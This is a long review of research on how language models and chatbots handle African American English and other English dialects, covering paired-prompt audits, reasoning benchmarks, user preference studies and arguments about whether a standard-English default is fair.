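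Twelve students from one university are a small sample, and they read other people's conversations. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers for a more active task. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the color of a watch. They got suggested answers in AAE for one video and in standard English for the other, and could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory.

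They trusted the standard English assistant more, were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating. Each difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also accepted its suggestions slightly more often. The two assistants did not differ significantly in social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone. These results cover only the roughly 400 people who recognized the AAE as AAE. Everyone rated both assistants, so differences in how the groups use the rating scale are not a problem for this comparison.

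The comments were again divided. One person found the AAE assistant "very relatable", while another said its AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 translate stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" into AAE, and used ten of the results after other participants had checked that they looked like AAE. People were therefore reacting to a few set phrases rather than real replies, and might have liked a more varied assistant better.

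Speakers of dialects other than AAE also dislike exaggerated dialect. In Oh and colleagues' comparisons, Irish speakers chose the reply with restrained dialect grammar 99 percent of the time, Nigerian speakers 91 percent and Scottish speakers 74 percent.

Adding more dialect features does not necessarily make a reply sound more like the dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) retrained an open Llama model to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety compared replies without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged replies from models trained on one variety to be more dialectal than replies from models with broader training. But the training method that pushed hardest for dialect features did not produce the replies they judged most dialectal. The researchers did not ask them whether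 any reply was insulting.

Ratings of models released in 2025 or later are scarce. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) comes close. It had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini write the next turn after each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist with expertise in AAE compared pairs of these turns in 200 trials and preferred GPT-4.1 mini to two versions of Gemini 76 and 72 percent of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the longest turns, and the linguist chose the longer turn in 72 percent of the trials that weren't ties. One linguist can't represent the range of opinion among AAE speakers, and none of the comparisons included the real speaker's words, so the result ranks the models without showing whether any of them was good.

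No one appears to have repeated Fleisig and colleagues' ratings with a chatbot from 2025 or 2026. Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots but recruited no outside participants to rate the replies. Later rating studies are mostly about how much dialect a chatbot should use, and do not compare how it treats speakers of different dialects. The evidence that speakers of minoritized varieties get more demeaning or condescending replies by default therefore still comes from GPT-3.5. A repeat would be more convincing if it used the same messages in dialect and in standard English, instead of comparing replies to family letters with replies to Reddit posts.

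## The same question asked in two dialects

Many researchers ask a chatbot the same question twice, once in a dialect and once in standard English. If the two versions mean the same thing but one regularly gets worse answers, the wording is the cause. This method tests whether the chatbot understood the user and answered well. Researchers usually don't check the dialect of the reply, so a chatbot could pass every test while writing only standard American English.

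The design comes from the matched-guise technique of the 1960s, in which people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. Baugh's calls to landlords followed the same logic. With a chatbot, researchers can also count how often the dialect changes the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 100 questions in both dialects:

| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE |
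|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English | 70 | 11 |
| Wrong in standard English | 4 | 15 |

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in each dialect and gets 81 right in standard English and 74 right in African American English (AAE). It gets 11 questions right only in standard English and 4 right only in AAE. Only these 15 questions matter for the comparison. If dialect made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 110 to 40, which would almost never happen by chance.

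### Four ways to make a pair

The hard part is writing two versions that differ only in dialect. Researchers can start with existing text, such as the AAE tweets that Groenwold and colleagues had crowd workers translate into standard American English. Many later studies have reused those pairs. The AAE is real, but people wrote the tweets for their followers rather than to complete a task.

Researchers can also pay native speakers of a dialect to rewrite standard English questions in that dialect. This gives natural wording on a relevant subject, but it is slow and expensive, and a rewriter may blur a detail that the answer depends on.

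A program called Multi-VALUE uses rules to convert text into dialect. It adds features from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, each with a probability based on how common it is in the dialect. According to Harvey and colleagues, obligatory features appear 100 percent of the time, moderately common ones 60 percent and rare ones 30 percent.

Suppose only two features could apply to "Is this jacket machine washable?", with a 60 percent chance of leaving out "is" and a 30 percent chance of replacing "this" with "this here". The chance that neither appears is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, and the "dialect" version is then identical to the original. More sentences stay unchanged in dialects with fewer listed features. The atlas lists 76 features as at least rare in Appalachian English but only 32 in Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States.

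A language model can also translate the questions. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate thousands of test questions, giving it three example sentences per dialect from the same atlas. This is quick and can change vocabulary as well as grammar. Harvey and colleagues advise against it because language models tend to exaggerate dialect, a complaint native speakers also made when they rated models' imitations.

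### Translations that also removed the swearing

Harvey and colleagues found serious problems in the pairs of tweets. The instructions to the crowd workers described standard English as the language of formal contexts and included spelling out acronyms, correcting the punctuation and removing emoticons. Those changes make a text more formal, whatever dialect it is in.

The workers were supposed to keep all swear words except the n-word, but they often cut others too. Harvey and colleagues searched the pairs for common swear words and found more in the AAE tweet than in its translation over 10 percent of the time. One worker replaced a string of insults with "What do you think?" Another worker was given a tweet that begins "Have you ever noticed ppl say 'that's funny'" and has no obvious AAE grammar. The worker mostly expanded "ppl" and the contractions, so the pair tests the effect of formality,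 not dialect.

Models tend to respond to abusive text with abusive text, so if a model reacts more harshly to the AAE tweets, the swearing may explain some of the difference. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with other people's non-AAE tweets, which should be about as informal. But the two sets would then differ in subject, which would remove the advantage of pairing.

Yang checked how close the paired texts are in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Pairs made with Multi-VALUE all scored above 0.98, while the tweets and their translations by crowd workers averaged 0.92. Tweets with some of their letters swapped scored 0.956, so the translations were further from the originals than text with typos was. Multi-VALUE's scores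 are high partly because it changes few words. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a question still has the same answer, because changing a single word can change the answer.

More fluent writing can itself improve the reply. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 versions of real users' requests for writing help and gave them to 34 open models. The quality of the replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. They studied non-native English rather than native speakers' dialects. But if a translator makes a text more fluent while changing its dialect, the standard version will probably get a better reply for both reasons.

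### Asking Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues designed their own audit to avoid these problems. It has five steps: choose a chatbot, collect realistic questions, convert them into other dialects, give them to the chatbot, and compare the quality of the answers. They tried it on Rufus, which uses one of Amazon's own models and can search product pages and customer reviews. They typed the questions into the Amazon app by hand, so they tested the whole product that shoppers use.

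The questions, such as "Is this coffee maker easy to clean and maintain?", came from lists published by Amazon. The researchers used Multi-VALUE to convert them into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, which made six dialects with the standard American originals. They then made each version less formal in stages, putting it in lowercase, then removing the punctuation, then adding typos. This gave them 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality.

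They counted a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and as incorrect if the reply contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, did not point to relevant text on the product's page. For example, when a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus replied that such sets "are known for their vintage aesthetic".

| Dialect | Significantly more unsure replies than standard American English? | Significantly more incorrect replies? |
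|---|---|---|
| African American | Not reported | Yes |
| Indian | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean | Yes | Yes |
| Appalachian | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chicano | Not reported | Not reported |

When both versions contained typos, the only significant difference that Harvey and colleagues report is that Singaporean English got more incorrect replies.

The result for Chicano English is of very little use because Multi-VALUE left many of the prompts unchanged. Gupta and colleagues also found that, depending on the task, 47 to 87 percent of the program's Chicano English conversions were nearly identical to the originals. But Multi-VALUE made so many changes to some Appalachian English prompts that Harvey and colleagues thought the meaning had been lost, and they generated new ones.

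The clearest pattern was that Rufus made more errors when a question about a specific product left out the word "is". It got the question wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6 percent) when "is" was included, and in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent) when it was left out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In those 25 cases, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

These 144 prompts seem to come from only six questions, each in 24 versions, so they are not independent tests. The gap is much too large to dismiss for that reason, but its exact size could differ with other questions. One possible explanation for the gap is that "this jacket machine washable" looks like a search query. If so, Rufus would also fail standard English speakers who type in shorthand. Harvey and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that training Rufus to handle the missing "is" would make it work much better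 for speakers of AAE and Singaporean English.

The missing "is" can't explain everything. According to the atlas, it is common in African American and Singaporean English but not in Indian English, yet Rufus did worse with Indian English on both measures.

Typing hundreds of questions into an app is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's, although they could not confirm that it was real. The copy also gave unsure replies more often when prompts were in minoritized dialects. In more than 90 percent of cases, the copy and the real Rufus either both gave an unsure reply or both did not. Much of this agreement could be chance if unsure replies are rare. Two unrelated programs that each gave unsure replies 5 percent of the time would also match in about 90 percent of cases.

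### From converted questions to real shoppers

Harvey and colleagues caution that, because a program generated the dialect prompts, their results are evidence of bias against text in AAE, not against Black Americans. The program, Multi-VALUE, changes grammar and some spelling but not vocabulary. Its developers had speakers check its output in Indian, African American, Appalachian and Chicano English, but not in Singaporean English.

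The larger unknown is how often real shoppers write this way. The failure rate for an individual shopper on questions like these would be roughly

(share of questions without "is" × 69%) + (share with "is" × 6%)

Someone who leaves out "is" in one question out of five would get a wrong answer about 18 percent of the time. For someone who leaves it out in one out of 20, the rate would be about 9 percent, not much worse than for a person who never does. The audit therefore identifies a specific fault very well but doesn't show how many people run into it. Harvey and colleagues call collecting prompts from speakers themselves the gold standard for that, but consider it too expensive for many outside auditors. Amazon may also have changed Rufus since the audit, which took place after the chatbot's US launch in September 2024.

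### Reasoning problems rewritten by AAE speakers

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems in both standard English and AAE. The problems come from seven established tests of programming, math, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote them in AAE, and those who worked on the programming problems had a background in computer science. Other AAE speakers checked that the wording was natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the numbers and conditions had not changed.

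Each problem has a known answer, so scoring does not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers tested 13 models in late 2024, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table shows some of the results when the models received only the problem, without further advice.

| Model | Correct in standard English | Correct in AAE | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
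| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 |
| Average of all 13 models | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

The gap was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. It averaged 6 to 7 points for programming, math and logic, and 9 points for planning.

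GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from one kind of problem. In the planning problems, a model must work out which steps in a list can happen at the same time and calculate how long the whole job takes. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of these in standard English but 31 percent in AAE. On the other 976 problems, its average gap was 2.9 points. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it solved 66 percent of the planning problems in AAE, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. GPT-4o could evidently interpret many of the AAE problems well enough to solve them, but it often failed to work through them without that instruction.

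But step-by-step instructions don't reliably narrow the gap. It narrowed for five of the 12 models that received them and widened for the other seven, including GPT-4, where it grew from 6.7 to 11.5 points. The small gap for o1 is more encouraging, because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length before answering, as many newer models do.

Lin and colleagues also told models to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. This generally raised scores, but scores on the AAE problems remained lower than those on the standard English problems without the extra step. The models also generated more text, so an AAE speaker who paid by the token would have paid more than a standard English speaker and still received less accurate answers.

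Rule-based conversion lowered scores less than human rewriting did. Human rewriters change phrasing as well as grammar, and some of their phrases are not in any list of AAE features. For example, one rewriter turned "encode the answer" into "wrap it up". Audits that use Multi-VALUE may therefore understate the problem for people who write in strong dialect.

But a phrase like "wrap it up" is also vaguer than "encode", even to someone who speaks AAE. In another case, the prompt said "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name. GPT-4o took this as a general statement and missed that it should use the name. So some of the gap could come from lost precision. The checks should have caught the worst cases, but no AAE speakers solved the problems. If AAE speakers also found the rewritten versions harder, dialect alone would not explain the models' lower scores.

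### Other dialects and newer models

EnDive covers more dialects than ReDial. It has 12 kinds of task in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singaporean English. Native speakers rated samples of GPT-4o's translations at least 6 out of 7 on average for fluency and for keeping the meaning. Gupta and colleagues tested five models. The table shows some of DeepSeek-V3's scores in AAE and standard English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

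| Task | AAE | AAE, step by step | Standard | Standard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 61% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 55% | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| Formal logic (FOLIO) | 62% | 64% | 74% | 74% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 85% | 86% | 86% | 74% |

The differences range from huge to negligible. As with GPT-4o on ReDial, step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the loss in math. It didn't do the same for the pronoun questions, where a translation that changes or removes a pronoun could easily change the answer. In the programming task, AAE scored 12 points higher than standard English under the step-by-step instruction only because the standard English score fell. DeepSeek-V3's scores in all five dialects stayed between 83 and 87 percent.

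EnDive's figures probably exaggerate the effect on ordinary users. Gupta and colleagues discarded translations that were too similar to the original, which removed 56.5 percent of the math problems in Indian English. On the remaining problems, without the step-by-step instruction, DeepSeek-V3 scored 29 points lower in Indian English than in standard English. If it did equally well in both dialects on the discarded problems, the gap over the full set would be less than 13 points.

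The standard English scores are also hard to account for. Only 26 of the 164 problems in another programming test passed the filter for AAE, and DeepSeek-V3's score of 92.31 percent corresponds to 24 correct answers. Its standard English score of 94.10 percent does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of either 26 or 164. Averaging several runs could produce that figure, but Gupta and colleagues do not mention doing so. This problem is unlikely to explain the very large gaps, but differences of 1 or 2 points in EnDive deserve little weight.

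The gap persists in newer models. Yang checked ReDial's answers, reworded some of its instructions, and ran the revised version on eight models, including GPT-5.5, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3. Models in every family and of every size did worse in AAE. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been due only to the models of 2024 or to a few faulty problems.

A correct answer can also come with a worse explanation. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared models' responses to AAE and standard English and found differences in both accuracy and the sophistication of the reasoning. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss the differences in reasoning.

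### Different restaurants for different dialects

Some requests have no correct answer, but the user's dialect can still affect the reply. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They phrased 30 requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English, and repeated each with 20 different samples of restaurants. The models had no other information about the user.

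Llama-3.1-70B recommended an average of 3.78 more Indian restaurants, almost a fifth of the list, when the request was in Indian English than when it was in Southern American English. The mixture of Hindi and English raised the number by 5.9. Mistral-Small-3.1 recommended 3.08 more Indian restaurants after Indian English, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, showed no significant difference between dialects. Its smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, recommended fewer Indian restaurants after the Hindi-English mixture than after Southern American English. Dialect also affected recommendations in some categories of Walmart products, but with no consistent pattern across models.

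Llama's lists were not obviously worse. Some users might appreciate the guess, while others might resent getting mostly Indian suggestions when they never mentioned a cuisine. Venkateswaran and colleagues did not ask any users. They also did not test a version in standard English, so the difference could come partly from the Southern dialect pushing models toward American restaurants.

The Hindi-English requests also differ in more than dialect. ChatGPT wrote them, and the paper's example changes "I'm hungry" to "I'm dying of hunger" and asks for "tasty food". Using Hindi also strongly suggests that the user knows the language, which is a much more direct clue to their background than an Indian English phrase.

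### A study in which dialect did not hurt

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the benchmarks. The models' replies to prompts in AAE and Singlish were slightly closer to reference texts from Wikipedia. The models also refused these prompts less often and gave less sanitized answers on sensitive subjects.

The largest differences were between prompts in dialect and prompts in standard English that stated the user's race or nationality. AAE prompts did about as well as standard English prompts without such a statement, and only Singlish prompts did better. In most of the replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, the model asked for more information or otherwise failed to complete the task, rather than refusing on safety grounds.

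The prompts were synthetic. Only a short instruction was in dialect, and the text to complete was in standard English, so a model could do the task while ignoring the dialect almost entirely. ReDial puts the whole problem in AAE, including the details needed to solve it. Haq and Saldías also tested only two small models, and closeness to a reference text is only a rough measure of quality. Their results are a reason not to assume that any trace of dialect makes an answer worse, but they don't undermine the findings on longer and harder questions.

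### Judging a writer is not answering a user

Other studies use paired texts to test how models judge the writer. Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in AAE or standard English and asked about its author. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, the models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted AAE speakers 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent of the time. They chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for AAE speakers and 22.8 percent for speakers of standard English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* asked ten open models about possible tenants, neighbors and roommates. AAE and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives such as "shady" or "corrupt" more likely, though the effects were small, while Nigerian Standard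 English made them less likely than standard American English did. Rita Orji, who co-wrote the paper, argues in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) that any difference must come from dialect because the versions mean the same thing. That claim is too strong, because the AAE sentences come from the tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticized, and a language model wrote the Nigerian versions. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* relies on the same tweets. A judgment about a writer also goes to someone else, such as a landlord or an employer, and the writer may never see it. A model that associates AAE with bad character could still give an AAE speaker good advice about washing a jacket, and a model without that prejudice could misread the question.

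## What dialect speakers say they want

Researchers have to ask dialect speakers whether they want answers in their dialect, because paired prompts can show whether a chatbot understands the dialect but not what its speakers want. So far, researchers have mostly asked Black Americans. Most respondents want programs to understand how they speak and write, but respondents disagree about whether programs should write that way too.

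### Being understood

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people about speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. The participants were mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Most felt that the technology ignored their cultural background and that they had to keep adjusting their speech to make it work. Many blamed themselves when it failed, even though they recognized that it wasn't designed for them. They still expected it to work well and were very willing to help improve it. The survey covered only regular users of voice technology, so it left out anyone who had given up on it.

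Dialect speakers have similar complaints about writing tools. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans, 12 of them under 35, about autocorrect, grammar checkers and ChatGPT. Several said autocorrect changed their slang into nonsense. One expected it to turn "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), into "flake". Others said spell checkers underlined their names in red, which made one woman self-conscious about words she knew were right. She and others wanted these tools to recognize African American English (AAE) and leave it alone, which a tool can do without writing any AAE itself.

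The 13 participants are not a varied group. The lead researcher recruited them through his own social media accounts and group chats, and many were graduate students or worked with technology. But their complaints match those of Liang and Wassink's much more varied group, so the wish to be understood is probably widespread.

### Choosing when a chatbot uses AAE

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted a program to use. Their survey described seven situations, including a personal assistant, an assistant at work, a customer service chatbot, an on-screen teacher, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. Participants chose one of five answers for each situation. The table shows what each answer would mean for someone who writes to a chatbot in AAE.

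| Answer | English of the reply |
|---|---|
| Always use standard English | Standard |
| Always use AAE | AAE |
| Detect the user's variety and adapt to it | AAE |
| Let the user switch between the two | Depends on the user's setting |
| No preference, as long as the system is effective | Either |

Participants most often chose standard English or a user-controlled switch. They leaned toward standard English in formal situations, especially for email, and were more open to African American English (AAE) in casual ones. Automatic detection, the only option that amounts to dialect matching, was more acceptable for text messages than in other contexts.

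Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE. The survey supports that, but people who chose a switch wouldn't necessarily turn it on. Some may want to use AAE every day, while others may never use it but still want it to be available to other people. A switch also doesn't settle what the default should be, because a chatbot has to write in some variety before the user changes any settings.

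The autocomplete questions are also about the user's own writing, not a chatbot's replies. Someone who wants standard English in their emails might still be happy for an assistant to reply in AAE. Participants had to be familiar with AAE but did not have to speak it, and 81 of the 104 had attended college, so the results may not represent AAE speakers as a whole.

### How model-written AAE compares with real speech

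People might prefer standard English from chatbots because models write AAE badly. To test how well models write it, Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to rate text without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. Each text began with part of a real interview or tweet, followed by either the speaker's own words or a continuation by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. Raters scored their agreement with six statements about the continuation from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average scores on four of the statements for interviews with AAE speakers.

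| Statement | Real speech | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains AAE features | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A Black American would say it | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like someone making fun of how some Black Americans speak | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| I would be offended if a chatbot said it | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

On average, raters found the models' AAE at least as authentic as the real speech and did not find it mocking or offensive. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Sandoval and colleagues had expected the models to do worse.

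But a higher score than real speech is not necessarily good. Raters were close to neutral on whether the real speakers' words contained AAE features, and they saw far more in GPT-4o mini's. The models may have used more dialect than people do, and Sandoval and colleagues accept that some AAE speakers could find that excessive. The students who rated chatbot dialogues for Finch and colleagues liked heavy AAE least.

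The results for tweets are less favorable to the models. Llama 3's continuations scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets, and raters were about neutral on whether the continuations would offend them. The real tweets are a poor standard for judging authenticity. They came from a collection of AAE, but raters gave their endings −0.57 for AAE features, almost the same as the −0.55 they gave to standard English from radio interviews. This may be because the end of a short tweet often contains no dialect features.

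Averages can also hide replies that a company would not want to send. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral continuation full of spellings such as "dat" and "tuh" was mocking. Another said they would be strongly offended by a GPT-4o mini text that praised a school's teachers and used far fewer respellings. It's hard to know whether others would have agreed, because most texts had only one rater. (The 8,654 judgments, at six per rating, make about 1,440 ratings for 1,357 texts.)

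Raters also thought the real AAE interviews sounded more like mockery (−0.88) than the radio interviews did (−1.47). Some of the suspicion therefore seems to be a reaction to AAE in print, whoever produced it.

The researchers told the models to write in AAE and gave them two to five real samples, which is help they would not normally get. In trials without samples, the models often ignored the instruction, refused or went off topic. The test shows that these models could produce passable AAE with this help, but not that they would do so when a user simply writes to them.

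### Speaking for someone and answering them

In Sandoval and colleagues' rating task, the models continued text a person had written. ChatGPT did the same in the interviews for *Should AI Mimic People?*, but participants reacted less favorably. Participants spent three minutes writing a piece of gossip as if texting their best friend. The interviewer then pasted it into ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

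One participant gave ChatGPT's continuation "A for effort" but said it did not sound like her. Another, a graduate student in informatics, called it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the language of 1970s films with Black characters. She thought ChatGPT should only answer questions, not continue what she was saying. She also suggested that a program should understand AAE speakers and perhaps answer them in AAE, as long as it avoided stereotypes. These positions are compatible, because only a continuation is meant to be in her own voice. She saw no answers in AAE during the exercise, so her reaction to the continuation doesn't show how she would have felt about them.

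Two other participants wanted programs to be able to converse in AAE. A third complained that ChatGPT was not Black enough. When he asked it for a dialogue between himself and someone else, the dialogue opened with "Hey, dude, how are you doing?" and his corrections did not help. The raters in Fleisig and colleagues' study were similarly divided, with some enjoying hearing their dialect and others feeling stereotyped.

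Many interviewees valued standard English for work. They used writing tools to make emails sound professional, and one thought the tools could help applicants get past automated screening. Another said Grammarly makes you sound "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", though she did not consider the two the same. She wanted that effect in some settings but complained that autocorrect "wasn't built for us".

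### What people choose and what they do

People's actions can differ from their survey answers. Basoah and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 498 AAE speakers. They expected an assistant that used AAE to earn more trust and have more of its suggestions accepted, but the standard English assistant did slightly better on both.

When participants had to say which assistant they preferred, the preference for standard English had an effect size of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with only 0.12 for the difference in how often they accepted the suggestions. Satisfaction with an assistant also only weakly predicted behavior. Its correlation with accepting suggestions was 0.29 for the AAE assistant and 0.38 for the standard one, so it accounted for about 8 and 14 percent of the variation in acceptance. A company that relied only on stated preferences would overestimate how much a switch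 to AAE would change what people do, at least in a task like this one.

The task was artificial, however. Each suggestion combined a friendly stock phrase with an expression of moderate confidence but left out the answer itself, so people who accepted it were trusting the answer because of how the assistant talked. If people could see a real answer, they could judge whether it was plausible, and the dialect might matter less.

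A more serious problem is that neither this experiment nor the one by Finch and colleagues tested a chatbot that replied in AAE to someone using AAE. Basoah and colleagues wrote the questions in standard English, and participants only clicked to accept or decline help. In Finch and colleagues' dialogues, the person talking to the chatbot used standard English throughout, with a standard American voice in the spoken versions. Participants in both experiments were therefore judging a program that used AAE when nobody had used it first. That could easily seem presumptuous, even to someone who would welcome a reply in AAE after using it themselves.

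The other two studies don't fill this gap. Sandoval and colleagues' survey asked about matching, but only in imagined situations, and when their interviewees wrote in AAE, the model continued their text instead of replying to it. A better test would have people write to a chatbot about their own concerns in whatever English they liked, randomly assign them replies in matching or standard English, and record whether they kept using the chatbot.

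### Why many prefer standard English

Stigma is one possible reason for the preference. A participant in Basoah and colleagues' experiment wrote that the standard assistant sounded "like an intelligent being" and that the AAE one didn't seem to know proper English. Someone who has heard all their life that AAE is incorrect may apply that judgment to a machine. But few comments were so explicit. The researchers classed 1.6 percent of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE assistant improper and 3.4 percent as calling it unnatural. Far more people praised the standard assistant for being easy to understand (15.6 percent) or for its formality (11.6 percent).

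These figures can't show how much stigma matters, because a person may find standard English clearer after years of schooling in it. Finch and colleagues suggest that people are simply used to technology that speaks standard English, and that their preferences might change if they used technology that speaks other dialects. Nobody has tested this by giving people a dialect-speaking chatbot for several months.

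Some objections are about who is using the dialect or who made the program, and more accurate grammar would not address them. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". The informatics student said she would be more comfortable with a program made by someone from her community.

The same experiment also tested a separate group of 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ communities in the United States. They had no clear preference between an assistant that used the slang and one that used standard English. They felt more social presence from the slang assistant but also found it more frustrating. So speakers of minority styles do not always want a computer to sound standard. Basoah and colleagues point out that people often grow up speaking AAE with their families but usually pick up Queer slang later.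 An imitation of AAE may therefore feel more personal. The slang phrases also differed from the AAE ones and may just have been more fun, as for one participant who enjoyed "being called diva".

People may also want a chatbot to seem Black without wanting it to write in AAE. Finch and colleagues' raters preferred an African American voice, even when the words were standard. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes earlier research on therapy chatbots in which people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race, and this preference was strongest among African American participants. An accent can signal identity even when the grammar is standard, but a text chatbot has no voice.

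### Speakers outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is much scarcer and mostly indirect. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) reports the views of students in India on prompting a model in English or in their mother tongue. Ten preferred English because they used it to learn and discuss technical subjects. Some used their mother tongue only in social settings, and three found writing in it hard. Some also thought the model was less capable in their mother tongue, which partly explains their choice.

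The split between technical and social settings resembles Sandoval and colleagues' results, but these students were choosing between languages rather than dialects. A student who prefers English to Hindi for programming may still write Indian English and expect the model to understand it. The study doesn't show whether such a student would want Indian English expressions like "prepone" or "do the needful" in the answer.

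*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), which is mainly about German dialects, describes an earlier survey of 37 speakers of creoles, languages that grew out of contact between other languages. Their wishes for technology varied by community, and those who were also highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in tools for their creole. If the same holds for English dialects, people who use standard English comfortably at work may care less about getting replies in dialect than those who don't. This is only a possibility, since the survey's 37 participants were spread over several communities.

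Oh and colleagues asked Irish, Nigerian and Scottish speakers, among others, to choose between chatbot replies, but none was in standard American English. The American findings may not apply to these speakers. The feeling that a company is appropriating Black speech depends on the history of race in the United States. A Nigerian or Indian office worker may use the local English in formal emails every day, so a reply in their own variety could also be a professional one.

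## Whether answering in standard English is unfair

Many speakers of African American English (AAE) would choose a chatbot that writes standard English, but that preference doesn't settle whether the default is fair. A default can affect even people who never use the chatbot, if it changes which English readers regard as correct. Critics make several complaints about the default, which call for different remedies.

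### When the answers are worse

The least disputed complaint is that some people get worse answers from chatbots because of the English they grew up with. This matters more when people can't easily avoid them. Harvey and colleagues note that online services increasingly expect people to use chatbots, even for filing taxes. Nayeem and Rafiei cite a 2026 report which found that 35 of the 36 OECD countries it covered used AI in at least one area of government, though not necessarily as a chatbot.

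This harm doesn't depend on the dialect of the reply. A company could remedy it by making its chatbot better at understanding dialect, while still answering everyone in standard English.

Most dialect speakers may also know standard English and be able to use it when accuracy matters, but they can't work around a fault they don't know about. A shopper who gets a list of other jackets from Amazon's Rufus can't tell that a missing "is" caused it. Switching also doesn't help people who don't write standard English comfortably, and they may need the chatbot's help most. Smith and colleagues call this switching "digital code switching" and consider it a burden even for those who can do it. They cite research on the psychological toll of code-switching between people, but acknowledge that it may not apply to typing to a program.

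When a user wants a reply in a particular dialect, the dialect is part of the service. Someone who asks for a wedding toast in Jamaican English and gets it in standard English has received a worse answer. Smith and colleagues extend this point to ordinary conversation, arguing that speakers of standard English can always use a chatbot in their own dialect, while other people can't if it writes only standard English. But this harms only users who want replies in their own dialect, so it doesn't show that every reply in standard English is unfair.

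### A default that passes for neutral

Even a perfect answer in standard English could do harm if it teaches people that other varieties are wrong. Smith and colleagues start from the view that no dialect is linguistically better than another. But chatbots default to standard American English, and people tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias). Users may therefore come to see the chatbot's English as correct and their own as a deviation. That would strengthen the standard language ideology that schools and employers already promote.

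Smith and colleagues predict the effect on users partly from research in American schools, where Black students felt compelled to adopt standard English, with consequences for their achievement and how they saw themselves. But a teacher grades students and can correct them in front of their classmates, while a chatbot usually just answers. Finding out whether regular users come to think less of their own dialect would take a long study.

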